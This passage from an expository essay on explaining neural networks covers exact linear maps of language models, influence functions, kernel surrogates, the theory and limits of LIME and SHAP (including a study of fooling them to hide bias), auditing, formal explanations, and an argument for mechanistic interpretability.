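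When an input lies close to a boundary, its exact formula may be wrong for the changes a user cares about. At (0.52, 0.5), the two-unit network outputs 0.02 and the exact formula is x1 − x2. If x2 is raised by 0.1, the formula gives −0.08, but the network outputs 0.08. Such errors will be more common in networks that divide the same space into more regions.

### Exact linear maps of language models

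Large language models generally use smooth curves in place of ReLUs, so they don't divide their inputs into regions with one formula each. Their normalisation and attention steps are also nonlinear. Normalisation divides a list of numbers by a measure of their spread, and attention combines information from different tokens (words or pieces of words) using weights that depend on the text. Golden (2025), in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, still found a way to write a model's whole computation for one input at a time as a linear map.

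The method relies on each of these steps having the form A(x)·x, where the multiplier A(x) depends on the input. For example, the Swish function used in some models is x·sigmoid(x), where the sigmoid is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. At x = 2, the sigmoid is 0.88 and the output is 1.76. Holding the multiplier fixed at 0.88 gives the linear function 0.88x, which still returns 1.76 at x = 2.

Golden freezes three things at the values they take on the chosen text: the spread in each normalisation step, the multiplier in each activation function, and the attention weights. What remains is a chain of matrix multiplications. Provided that the layers have no biases, as in many openly available models, the output is exactly:

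y = J₀x₀ + J₁x₁ + … + Jₖxₖ

Here x₀ to xₖ are the lists of numbers that represent the tokens, each J is a matrix, and y is the list from which the model predicts the next token. Golden tested this on several families of models, up to Qwen 3 14B (about 14 billion parameters). The relative error was below 10⁻¹³, about as small as the computer's arithmetic allows. Computing the matrices for a text of eight tokens took 10 to 20 seconds.

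The matrices are much too big to read. For Llama 3.2 3B, each has 3,072 rows and 3,072 columns, so the matrices for an eight-token text contain about 75 million numbers. Golden therefore splits each matrix into a sum of simple parts and finds that the few largest account for most of it. Given "The bridge out of Marin is the", Llama predicted "most". The largest parts responded to input words such as "bridge" and "Marin" and pushed the output towards words such as "most" and "first".

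Golden also used the maps to steer models. Adding the map computed from the phrase "The Golden Gate" to the middle of Qwen 3 8B made it continue "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". This suggests that the maps capture something about meaning, though these were pilot results from three prompts.

The exact match is weaker evidence than it looks, because many linear formulas match a function at any single point. At (0.8, 0.2), for example, 0.75·x1 gives the two-unit network's output of 0.6 exactly. Golden's map is a better candidate for an explanation because it comes from the network's own components, but it doesn't show how the output would respond to a change in the input. The Swish function with its multiplier frozen at x = 2 has a slope of 0.88, while the real slope there is 1.09, because raising x also raises the multiplier. At x = 1, the frozen function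 gives 0.88 and the real one gives 0.73. In a ReLU network, the exact formula gives the correct output and slopes throughout a region. In a language model, the ordinary slopes don't reproduce the output, and the frozen map reproduces it but has the wrong slopes.

Golden acknowledges that the map is accurate only at the input it was computed for, and that it would be extremely different a short distance away. He thinks this matters less for text, because there are no words between two neighbouring words. But someone who wants to know how replacing "Marin" with "Oakland" would change the output still has to rerun the model.

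*As Language Models Scale, Low-order Linear Depth Dynamics Emerge* (2026) instead gives up exactness to build a linear surrogate with only 32 dimensions, which is valid within one context. For GPT-2-large, an older language model, the surrogate reproduced almost perfectly how sensitive the output was to additions at each layer. For surrogates of a fixed size, the agreement improved as the language models grew, which is encouraging for predicting the effects of interventions.

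### Influence functions

All of these methods hold the parameters fixed and show how the output depends on the input. Another approach is to study how the output depends on the parameters, and through them on the training data. Influence functions estimate how the trained parameters would shift if one training example were given less weight.

Training looks for the parameters θ that minimise the average loss J(θ) over N examples, where the loss L measures how wrong the network is about one of them. Now reduce the weight of an example z by a small amount ε, so that training minimises J(θ) − εL(z, θ). At the new minimum θ(ε) the slope is zero:

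∇J(θ(ε)) − ε∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

Here ∇ stands for the list of slopes with respect to every parameter. Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives:

H · dθ/dε − ∇L(z, θ*) = 0, so dθ/dε = H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*)

θ* is the original minimum and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how J curves there. Removing the example entirely means setting ε to 1/N, so the new parameters are roughly θ* + (1/N)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*). Multiplying the shift by the slopes of the loss on a test example estimates how much that loss would change.

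Suppose a model has one parameter, θ, and fits it to the numbers 1, 2 and 6, with a loss of half the squared error. The best θ is the mean, 3. H is 1, and the slope of the loss on the 6 is 3 − 6 = −3, so the estimate of θ without the 6 is 3 − 3/3 = 2. Retraining without the 6 gives 1.5. The estimate assumes that the effect of removing an example is proportional to its weight, which is nearly true with thousands of examples but not with three.

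Neural networks cause worse problems because their loss has many minima, training usually stops before reaching one, and H may have no inverse. Practitioners therefore replace H with a better-behaved approximation and add a damping term λ. Barez and colleagues report that the original form of influence functions performs poorly in practice.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, investigated why. They removed 20 training examples, one at a time, and compared the estimated change in test loss with three versions of the real change. These are the correlations for networks trained on handwritten digits:

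| Network | Retraining from scratch | Retraining from the trained parameters | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multilayer perceptron | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 |

PBRF stands for proximal Bregman response function. It is the set of parameters that minimises:

(1/N) Σ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) − εL(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

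θˢ is the trained network's parameters, f is its output, and D is a measure of the gap between two outputs, derived from the loss. The middle term makes the network worse on the removed example. The other two keep its predictions on the training data, and its parameters, close to what they were.

So influence functions estimate what would happen if someone made the existing network forget an example while changing as little else as possible, rather than what the network would have learned without it. Bae and colleagues argue that this is still useful for tasks such as finding mislabelled training data. That seems right, but it means we can't read "this example caused that output" in the most natural way, as a claim about what would have happened if the network had been trained without the example. With only 20 removals per network, the individual correlations are rough, but the difference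 between the columns is too large to be due to chance.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applied this interpretation to language models. *Steering by Influence* (2026) adopts it too, using influence to weight the examples in activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by altering its internal activations. It describes the damped formula as the exact influence on the PBRF. This is true for an infinitesimal change in an example's weight, but the formula gives only a linear estimate of the effect of removing the example completely.

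### Neural tangent kernel surrogates

The slopes with respect to the parameters can also show which inputs a network treats alike. If the same small parameter changes would raise the output on two inputs, the network is using the same internal computations for both. The neural tangent kernel measures this by multiplying the two inputs' lists of slopes entry by entry and adding up the products.

In the two-unit network at (0.8, 0.2), the slopes for unit A are 0.8 and 0.2 for its incoming weights, 1 for its bias and 0.6 for its outgoing weight. The slopes are 0 for all of unit B's parameters and 1 for the output bias. After scaling so that identical inputs score 1, the similarity between (0.8, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.2) is 0.998. The similarity between (0.8, 0.2) and (0.2, 0.8) is only 0.33, because different units produce the output at the two points, even though the output is 0.6 at both.

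Engel, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Faithful and Efficient Explanations for Neural Networks*, built surrogates from a version of this kernel that sums over a classifier's outputs. The surrogate's score for a class is a weighted sum of the new input's similarities to every training example, plus a constant, so each example contributes a specific amount to the score. Unlike OpenBox, this method involves fitting, since the weights come from training the surrogate on the network's training data.

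The researchers measured fidelity by checking whether the surrogate and the network ranked test inputs by confidence in the same order. The rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.88 across eight combinations of model and dataset. For the language model BERT it was 0.78, which means that the surrogate and the network ordered about one pair of inputs in nine differently. This is good for a surrogate that covers the whole range of inputs, but far from exact.

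Engel and colleagues also used the kernel to trace poisoned training data. They poisoned a tenth of the training photos by adding a yellow square and giving them all the same label, so the network learned to give that label to any photo with a square. They flagged a test photo if at least three of its five most similar training photos were poisoned. This caught every poisoned test photo with almost no false alarms, but it required knowing which training photos were poisoned. A simpler kernel based on the network's internal activations did nearly as well, even though its surrogate was much less faithful to the network (a rank correlation of 0.43 instead of 0.64 on clean photos). Success at tracing the poison is therefore poor evidence that a surrogate describes the network well.

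The shares were hard to use as explanations because no small group of training examples dominated any decision the researchers examined. Each score was the sum of many small contributions, and Engel and colleagues warn that showing people only the top few examples could mislead them. The full kernel was also slow to compute, taking 389 hours for an image network and 1,200 for BERT, though randomly compressing the slopes cut these times to about an hour and 22 minutes, respectively, with little loss of fidelity.

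### Which parameters are behind a mistake?

Levin, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Where do Models go Wrong?*, used the slopes to find parts of an image network that contribute to its errors. Their parameter-space saliency is the size of the slope of the loss with respect to each parameter, for one misclassified image. They average it over each filter, a group of weights that detects a particular pattern, and then compare the result with the filter's usual value:

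saliency = (filter's average slope − its mean over all images) / its standard deviation

Without the comparison, filters in the early layers would always come out on top, because they affect every image.

To test whether the salient filters caused errors, the researchers switched them off in ResNet-50, a network that classifies ImageNet photos. Switching off the 30 or so most salient filters for each image corrected 12% of the misclassified images. Switching off the top 100 reduced confidence in the wrong class by up to 30%, compared with about 7% for random filters. The saliency therefore contains information about the errors, although most of the images remained misclassified.

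Levin and colleagues found that images with similar saliency tended to share a type of mistake. For example, the network confused beagles with basset hounds in photos taken from above or with the dog's legs out of view, which hid one of the main differences between the breeds. They also found that retraining a few salient filters on one misclassified image corrected errors on other images with similar saliency. Comparing saliency across images therefore does more than explain a single decision, since it groups errors by cause and suggests a way to fix them.

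Saliency can identify the right part of a network without identifying the faulty parameter. The faulty two-unit network has a weight of 0.9 instead of 1 in unit B, so it outputs 0.43 instead of 0.5 at (0.2, 0.7). If the loss is half the squared error, its slope is zero for every parameter in unit A, which correctly leaves B as the place to look. But within B, the slope is 0.049 in size for the wrong weight and 0.07 for the bias, which is correct. Someone who adjusted the bias would fix this output and break others. Saliency also requires the right answer, because the loss can't be computed without it. Parameter decomposition, which looks for meaningful parts of a network across many inputs, is a more ambitious attempt to locate what the parameters do.

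### What exactness buys

Unlike a poorly fitting LIME surrogate, an exact formula does not misrepresent the output it explains. But it covers only one region of a ReLU network, or a single text for a language model. Chu and colleagues write that interpreting results one by one is "far from" understanding a network's overall behaviour, and they address this by collecting the formulas for all the regions.

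The collection can be complete without being any easier to understand. The network for boots and bags has 6,304 parameters. Its 78 formulas contain 122,460 coefficients and constants, not counting the inequalities that define where each formula applies. The formulas describe the network exactly on those regions, but they are about 19 times as long as the list of parameters. Even with just two formulas, x1 − x2 and x2 − x1, a reader has to notice how they are related to see that the network computes the distance between its inputs.

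## How far can a local surrogate be trusted?

The exact formulas in the previous section require a network's parameters. LIME and SHAP (the usual name for estimated Shapley values) only require running the network, and most doubts about local explanations concern methods like these. Some of their failures come from design choices that another method could avoid, while others affect any method that observes only a limited number of outputs.

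### What LIME's coefficients converge to

LIME draws its samples at random, so two runs on the same input can give different scores. The scores converge as the number of samples grows. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, derived the values they converge to when the model being explained is linear, which should be an easy case.

They studied the version of LIME for tables of numbers. It splits the range of each feature into four boxes with equal shares of the data. The simplified feature is 1 if a sample falls in the same box as the input and 0 if it doesn't. If the model's slope for feature j is aⱼ, LIME's coefficient converges to:

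βⱼ = −aⱼθⱼ / [ αⱼ(1 − αⱼ) ]

Here αⱼ is the proximity-weighted share of samples inside the box, and θⱼ compares the density of the weighted samples at the box's two edges. The formula is equivalent to a simpler one:

coefficient = slope × (weighted average of the feature inside the box − weighted average outside it)

A feature that the model ignores has a slope of 0, so its coefficient in the surrogate is also 0. Garreau and von Luxburg tested this on the model 10·x1 − 10·x2 with eight irrelevant features added. LIME gave x1 a coefficient of about 11.4, x2 about −4.1, and the others roughly 0. It found the right features, but the sizes of the coefficients mean little, since the model's slopes for x1 and x2 are equally steep.

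A feature vanishes from the explanation when the averages inside and outside the box are equal, which happens if the centre of the weighted samples is in the middle of the box. Changing the kernel width moves this centre, which lies near the average of the data for a wide kernel and near the input for a narrow one. When the researchers reduced the width from 1 to 0.53, x2 disappeared from the explanation while x1 stayed.

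Under this formula, narrowing the kernel, which is supposed to make the explanation more local, can give a feature's effect the wrong sign, even for a linear model. For example, if a feature has a mean of 0, a standard deviation of 1 and a slope of 10, and the input is 0.5 (in the box from 0 to 0.67), the coefficient is 1.3 at a kernel width of 1, zero at a width of 0.70 and −1.1 at a width of 0.5.

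This is a fault of the boxes rather than of local surrogates in general. A linear surrogate fitted to the raw numbers would recover a linear model's slopes at any width. The analysis also measures distance between the raw values, whereas LIME by default measures it after converting them to ones and zeros. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*, analysed the default version and again found coefficients proportional to a linear model's slopes. For models that divide the inputs into cells, as decision trees do, they found artefacts that could mislead people.

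The theory also predicts how much repeated runs should vary. The random error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of samples, so four times as many samples halve it. In 20 runs with 10,000 samples each, the coefficients for 10·x1 − 10·x2 stayed close to the predicted values. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) cites five studies of LIME's instability and related problems. Taking more samples reduces the random part of that instability. The spread across runs can be used to estimate uncertainty, and Bayesian versions of LIME and SHAP give a range for each score.

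However, sampling is only one source of uncertainty. *Counterfactuals and Causability in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021) describes a study that also found variation with the sampling proximity and between data points. Extra samples don't correct a badly chosen width. In the example above, they would only make a user more confident that the feature doesn't matter.

### No neighbourhood is right for every purpose

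Choosing a kernel width means choosing a neighbourhood. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that many other methods make a similar choice, including some that nobody designed as surrogates. They define a local approximation of a network f around an input x₀ as:

g* = argmin over g in G of E[ ℓ(f, g, x₀, ξ) ]

G is a family of simple models, ξ is random noise that perturbs the input, and ℓ measures the mismatch between f and g on the perturbed copy. E stands for the average over the noise. With linear formulas as G, eight methods fit this definition:

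| Method | How it perturbs the input | What the surrogate must match |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | Removes random features, favouring copies close to the original | Outputs |
| KernelSHAP | Removes random features, with Shapley weights | Outputs |
| Occlusion | Singles out one feature at a time | Outputs |
| C-LIME | Adds random noise | Outputs |
| SmoothGrad | Adds random noise | Slopes |
| Plain gradient | Adds vanishingly small noise | Slopes |
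| Integrated Gradients | Multiplies the whole input by a random number from 0 to 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient × input | Multiplies the whole input by a number just below 1 | Slopes |

Han and colleagues then prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem. Let d be the smallest worst-case error that any formula in G can achieve over all inputs. However well an explanation fits its own neighbourhood, its error reaches at least d in some other neighbourhood.

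For the two-unit network that computes |x1 − x2|, d is 0.5. The constant 0.5 is off by at most that much, and no linear formula has a smaller worst-case error. The formula x1 − x2 is exact near (0.8, 0.2) but off by 1.2 at (0.2, 0.8).

The theorem is close to obvious, since a straight line can't follow a bent curve everywhere. It applies to exact formulas like OpenBox's as well as to LIME. It is useful in practice because it shows that the question "Which explanation is best?" is incomplete without a specified neighbourhood.

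Han and colleagues suggest that a method's surrogate should recover the network if the network is linear. For continuous inputs, plain gradients, SmoothGrad and C-LIME pass this check. Integrated Gradients, KernelSHAP and a version of LIME that sets features to zero fail, because they return each weight multiplied by the corresponding input value. Tests on 100 cases from a World Health Organization life expectancy dataset gave the same results.

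The researchers also took the features that each method ranked as least important, perturbed them, and measured how much a neural network's output changed. LIME, KernelSHAP and Integrated Gradients did best when the perturbation set features to zero, while plain gradients and SmoothGrad did best when it added noise. A benchmark's designer can therefore unintentionally determine which method scores best through the choice of perturbation, which is a good reason to be wary of claims that one method is the most faithful.

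### Scores that don't show which way an output will move

A feature attribution can also fail in the neighbourhood that interests the user. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves this for methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline data, a property called local accuracy in the case of Shapley values. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

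The theorem is about a user who wants to tell apart two ways in which the output might respond when one feature changes by up to δ. The output might rise in one case and fall in the other, for example. There are two conditions:

- Some of the baseline data must lie outside the range of values that the user is asking about.
- The possible models must include functions that do anything the user wants to test within that range and consist of a few linear pieces elsewhere. ReLU networks of moderate size meet this condition.

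Then any rule for choosing between the two behaviours on the basis of the scores satisfies:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rule's lowest success rate on models with one of the behaviours, and specificity is its lowest success rate on models with the other. Guessing by coin flip gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches the limit.

Completeness requires the scores to sum to the difference between the model's output and its average output, and that average depends on what the model does far from the input. For example, three models with a single input x, spread evenly between 0 and 1, could compute x, 1 − x and the constant 0.5. At x = 0.5, each model's output equals its average of 0.5, so a complete method has to give x a score of zero in all three. Yet raising x would raise the first model's output, lower the second's and leave the third's unchanged.

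Two models that behave identically near an input can also get different scores. Near x = 0.5, a model that outputs x up to 0.6 and then stays at 0.6 behaves exactly like one that always outputs x. But its average output is 0.42, so its score is 0.08 instead of zero.

A positive feature score doesn't imply that raising the feature would raise the output, and a zero score doesn't imply that the feature is irrelevant. People do draw these conclusions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that some eligibility criteria had no effect on a measure of survival.

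SHAP satisfies both completeness and linearity, so Sarpong and Commey aren't quite right to describe the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. But satisfying those two requirements doesn't help with this kind of question.

The theorem concerns the worst case, and the scores might be more reliable for trained networks than for the models in its proof. To test this, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. For 20 test inputs per network, they varied one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range and compared the results with the scores. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment, at predicting the direction of change and at identifying the features with large effects.

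The theorem doesn't cover LIME, SmoothGrad or plain gradients, and these did much better on some of the five tabular datasets. On the three image datasets, every method did about as well as guessing. The image test was harsh, though, because each feature was a single pixel, and one pixel rarely changes a classifier's output much.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that running the network on many changed inputs can still answer the user's question. Suppose someone wants to know whether changing ten pixels by 5% can move the output by more than 1%. If the output can't change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs will detect such an effect over 90% of the time without false alarms. The number of runs needed grows exponentially with the number of features, so this works only for questions about a few features.

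### Regional attributions

Amoukou and Brunel give another example in which distant inputs affect a local score. Their model computes a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ when x₆ is negative and a₃x₃ + a₄x₄ when it is positive. When x₆ is negative, small changes to x₃ don't affect the output, but Shapley values still give x₃ a score, even if all the features are independent and the calculation is exact.

If x₆ is equally likely to be positive or negative, the score is a quarter of a₃ times the distance of x₃ from its mean, because x₃ is revealed before x₆ in half of the orderings, when there is still a 50% chance that x₃ will matter. The score is useful to someone who doesn't know x₆ yet, since they would want to know x₃, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know what this output depends on.

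The researchers report that LIME has similar trouble with this model, and propose an alternative, R-LOCO. It fits one predictor with all the features and others that each leave out one feature, then records how much worse each case's prediction becomes without each feature. It groups cases that lose accuracy in similar ways and gives each case its group's average scores. In the example, leaving out x₃ does not make predictions worse when x₆ is negative, so x₃ should score zero in that group.

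This is a sensible compromise between explaining one input and averaging over all of them, but it requires fitting an extra predictor for every feature. Its scores also measure how useful a feature is for prediction, not whether increasing that feature would raise or lower a particular network's output.

### Disagreement between methods

People who use these methods at work often get conflicting explanations. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen a bankruptcy count towards the denial of a loan in one explanation and against the denial in another.

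Nearly all the participants (24) said that the sizes of scores from different methods aren't comparable. They cared more about which features ranked highest, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues turned these concerns into measures. For example, feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common, so two top-five lists with three features in common score 0.6.

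The researchers applied such measures to six methods, four datasets and eight kinds of model, and found frequent disagreement. Sarpong and Commey reported a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction.

Krishna and colleagues also showed conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, they either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing their favourite method, or didn't know what to do.

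Han and colleagues' analysis suggests that much of this disagreement arises because the methods approximate the network in different neighbourhoods, and isn't error. The methods are therefore suited to different questions, as the linear fit and the Shapley values were for the two-unit network. The greater worry is that so few of the data scientists had a principled way to choose between the questions.

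*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that different explanation methods agree, which lets developers adjust how much the methods disagree. This could help if it produces networks that behave more simply around each input, but methods can agree and still all be misleading.

Explanations can also conflict because the networks differ. If two features carry almost the same information, one training run may produce a network that relies on the first, and another run a network that relies on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each network will then change from run to run, while one that stays the same must either be wrong about some of the networks or leave the two features unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, checked in the proof assistant Lean, that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete in such cases. This is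 a problem for someone using a ranking to learn about the data, but not for someone who only wants to explain one fixed network.

### Hiding a biased classifier

Many of the altered inputs that LIME and SHAP use look nothing like real data. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a dishonest developer could exploit this. They combined classifiers that decided purely by race or gender with a component that recognised artificial-looking inputs. The combined system applied the biased classifier to real cases and used a harmless feature to decide artificial ones.

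They tested this on data about 6,172 defendants in Florida, 1,994 US communities and 1,000 German credit applicants. LIME and SHAP generally presented the harmless features as the important ones. Their explanations were accurate in a sense, because the harmless rule governed most of the inputs the two methods had tried.

This weakness comes from unrealistic samples, so methods that sample more realistic inputs should be harder to fool. An auditor could also have caught these classifiers without any explanation, by comparing their decisions about real people in different groups. The experiment is still a strong reason not to accept a LIME or SHAP explanation as proof of fairness from a company that has a motive to hide bias.

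### What a limited number of queries can't settle

Better samples and scores would fix many of these problems, but not all. In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) ask what a recipient learns from an explanation beyond the prediction itself. They start with the class of functions the model could be, given what the recipient already knows. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on other inputs that was still possible given the original prediction alone.

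If the recipient knows that the model is linear, the prediction and the slopes at one point determine the whole function. The slopes become worthless if the model is instead linear except for wiggles too small to matter in practice, because a wiggle at that point could produce any slope.

Günther and colleagues prove similar results for several kinds of explanation:

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the recipient knows that |
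|---|---|---|
| Slopes at the input | Any differentiable function | The slopes are limited and can't change too quickly |
| SHAP scores | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| A rule that holds for most of a region | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |
| Some input with a different label | A decision tree of any depth | The tree's depth is limited |

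Any finite number of such explanations is still uninformative in the cases in the middle column. A rule that holds for *all* of a region is informative for trees of any depth. So is the *nearest* input with a different label, because every closer input must have the original label. But software usually searches for a nearby input without guaranteeing that it is the nearest.

These results apply to exact slopes as well as estimated ones. But OpenBox also gives the boundaries of the region where its formula holds, so a recipient knows how the network behaves throughout that region.

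A method that only runs the network can't establish such a region on its own, which seems to be the most basic constraint on explaining a network this way. However many points the method tests, the network could behave differently between them, unless the user knows a limit on how quickly the output can change. The 20,000-run test by Bilodeau and colleagues depends on such a limit.

However, the constraint concerns what explanations can establish with certainty. Günther and colleagues count a function as ruled out only if it is impossible, while people normally rule out functions that are just unlikely. They leave open whether many explanations could support conclusions that hold with high probability. Their theorems also cover only tabular data.

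Checking someone else's explanations is also hard. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, consider users who pool the decisions and explanations they have received and look for inconsistencies. They find that this can take a very large number of queries, especially with many features. The number depends heavily on how local the explanations are, because the smaller the region an explanation covers, the fewer of the other users' cases fall inside it and can be used to check it.

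*XAudit* (2022) presents a more optimistic view of using explanations to audit a model. In its experiments, explanations substantially reduced the average number of queries an auditor needed, although the worst cases still required many. The paper leaves approximate or incorrect explanations to future work, so the reduction may not hold when a company fabricates its explanations.

Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, argue that post-hoc methods without access to a model's internals can never certify that it reasons fairly. This is right if "reasons" refers to the model's internal steps, since two networks can compute the same function in different ways. If reasoning fairly only means that the decision wouldn't change with a person's race, querying the model can provide strong evidence, though not a guarantee.

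### Explanations with a guarantee

People who have the model itself can get guarantees. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (Marques-Silva, 2022) surveys methods that translate a model into logical constraints and use automated reasoning to prove properties of it. An abductive explanation is a set of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A contrastive explanation is a set of features for which changing only their values could change the prediction.

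Suppose a classifier labels two inputs "far apart" if the two-unit network's output is above 0.5, and "close" otherwise. For (0.5, 0.2), the output is 0.3, so the label is "close". The value x1 = 0.5 is an abductive explanation by itself, because no value of x2 between 0 and 1 is more than 0.5 away from it. The value x2 = 0.2 isn't one, because the label would be "far apart" if x1 were 0.9. Since changing x1 alone can change the label, x1 is a contrastive explanation.

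LIME's scores don't come with such a guarantee. Marques-Silva mentions a case where an informal method's explanation was consistent with both approving and refusing a loan.

Finding a proof can take a lot of computation, because the proof has to cover every possible input. The problem is often NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm is fast in all cases. The first experiments with formal explanations raised doubts about whether they were practical.

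Marques-Silva replies that theoretically hard problems are often manageable in practice. Modern solvers routinely handle logical formulas with millions of variables, and there are fast algorithms for decision trees and some other simple models. For random forests, which combine many decision trees, formal explanations have been quicker to compute than informal ones.

Large neural networks are a harder case because they have so many conceivable activation regions. One proposal is to approximate a complex model with a simpler surrogate and compute formal explanations of the surrogate. The guarantee then covers only the surrogate, and someone still has to show that the surrogate matches the network.

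## Must explanations of single decisions fall short of understanding the whole model?

Even a proof that certain features guarantee a prediction covers only one decision. Kästner and Crook think that explanations of single decisions, however reliable, can't give people the understanding they need to use AI safely. Their argument, which they published in 2024, has four premises:

1. Researchers in explainable AI develop many methods, identify situations in which somebody needs an explanation, and match the methods to the situations. Kästner and Crook call this a "divide-and-conquer" strategy.
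2. Each method gives narrow information, such as which features influenced an output or which change would have reversed it.
3. Society wants AI systems to be safe, and this requires insights that generalise, so that people can anticipate how a system will behave on new inputs.
4. The narrow pieces of information don't add up to such insights.

They conclude that researchers should look for a system's functional organisation, meaning the parts that form during training, what each part does and how the parts work together. This research is called mechanistic interpretability.

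Kästner and Crook's main example is CLIP, an image model that learned to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. Researchers could fool it by sticking a written label on an object. For example, CLIP classified an apple labelled "phone" as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this. A feature attribution would highlight the label but wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on the label instead of the fruit. Researchers who studied the inside of the network found neurons that respond both to images and to text. According to Kästner and Crook, knowing this made CLIP's behaviour with written labels easy to explain and predict.

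The example is persuasive evidence that explanations of single decisions can fail to warn of surprises. Someone with a thousand explanations of CLIP's decisions on ordinary photos would have had little reason to worry about labels, because few of the photos would have had a misleading one. Someone who knew that the same neuron responds to phones and to the word "phone" might have foreseen the problem. The example is less persuasive once the first labelled apple has turned up, because a single highlighted label is enough to make a sensible person guess that CLIP reads labels, and they can test the guess with a pen and some paper. Someone who knew only about the neurons could also infer that a label might mislead CLIP, but not that it would outweigh a clearly visible apple.

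### What the argument does and doesn't target

Kästner and Crook also consider global methods. They say that an ideal one could supply holistic understanding, but that no existing one comes close. They mention partial dependence plots, which show how a model's average output changes with one feature.

The two-unit network that computes |x1 − x2| shows why such plots fall short. The plot for x1 is a curve that falls from 0.5 at x1 = 0 to 0.25 at x1 = 0.5 and rises back to 0.5 at x1 = 1. The plot for x2 is identical. A function that adds the heights of the two curves and subtracts 1/3 has exactly the same two plots, but it returns 0.67 when both inputs are 0, while the network returns 0. Someone who saw only the plots couldn't tell which function they came from, or that the network's output depends on the gap between the inputs.

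Kästner and Crook would keep the existing methods as a complement to mechanistic interpretability, partly because the latter takes so much skill, time and money that it may only be worthwhile when the stakes are high. The existing methods are also useful. LIME has helped people choose the better of two classifiers, and telling people what would have changed a decision gives them some control over their situation.

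Researchers who want to understand a whole model don't demand an explanation of every parameter. A pattern can involve many parameters and still have a short description. For example, the part of one image network that detects curves has about 50,000 parameters. Patterns can also recur in different places, so researchers don't have to start again each time. For some purposes, a fairly abstract description may be enough.

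### Do narrow explanations add up?

Critics of the argument should look most closely at the fourth premise, which Kästner and Crook at first assert without giving reasons. In their preprint, they write that even many outputs of various methods don't allow anyone to infer how the whole system works. In the published version, they make the weaker claim that "independent application" of the methods doesn't allow it, and later in that version they give two reasons.

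One reason is that each method picks up a specific kind of information. EEG, for comparison, measures electrical potentials in the brain and can't reveal the brain's structure. A similar limit certainly applies to methods that only run the network. No number of LIME or SHAP explanations could distinguish the two-unit network from one that splits the same computation among four units.

But the third premise was about anticipating behaviour on new inputs, and the two networks behave identically on all of them. The EEG comparison shows that outputs don't reveal functional organisation, but not that people need to know that organisation to predict behaviour.

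Together, explanations of single decisions sometimes let a reader predict how the whole model will behave. If we fit a tight linear surrogate at each of 20 random inputs to the two-unit network, the coefficients will be +1 and −1 wherever x1 is larger, and −1 and +1 wherever x2 is larger. A reader who compares the 20 results will soon suspect that the network computes the distance between its inputs. Páez, who otherwise criticizes local methods, concedes in a footnote to *Understanding with Toy Surrogate Models in Machine Learning* that developers can use them to reach general hypotheses by induction.

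Induction from single decisions to the whole model can fail. Günther and colleagues' theorems imply that no finite number of slopes or SHAP scores rules out odd behaviour on other inputs unless the reader already knows something about the model. CLIP shows that this problem also arises in practice. But people still learn about systems from tests, which have the same limitation.

Kästner and Crook's other reason is that the results of different methods often remain unconnected. This is a point about how researchers work, since they could connect the results by forming a hypothesis, testing it with another method and revising it. But Kästner and Crook would then count the work as mechanistic interpretability, which they say differs from traditional explainable AI in how it coordinates its methods, not in which methods it uses. The premise that the results of traditional explainable AI don't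 add up is then close to true by definition, because any results that researchers coordinate no longer count as traditional explainable AI.

So Kästner and Crook argue for the premise as it applies to a network's internal organisation, but largely assume it for prediction. It's still a fair complaint that many researchers produce individual explanations without ever asking what they have in common.

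The four premises don't establish the conclusion on their own, because someone could accept them all and still prefer to test systems thoroughly. Kästner and Crook reply that there are too many possible inputs to test, which makes it hard to rule out failures in, say, a system that scans for weapons at an airport. They consider knowledge of the system's organisation a necessary complement to testing. They admit that this knowledge won't allow precise predictions of everything a model does once people use it in a particular social setting, and claim only that it should generalise better than explanations designed for one context.

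### Surrogates as scientific models

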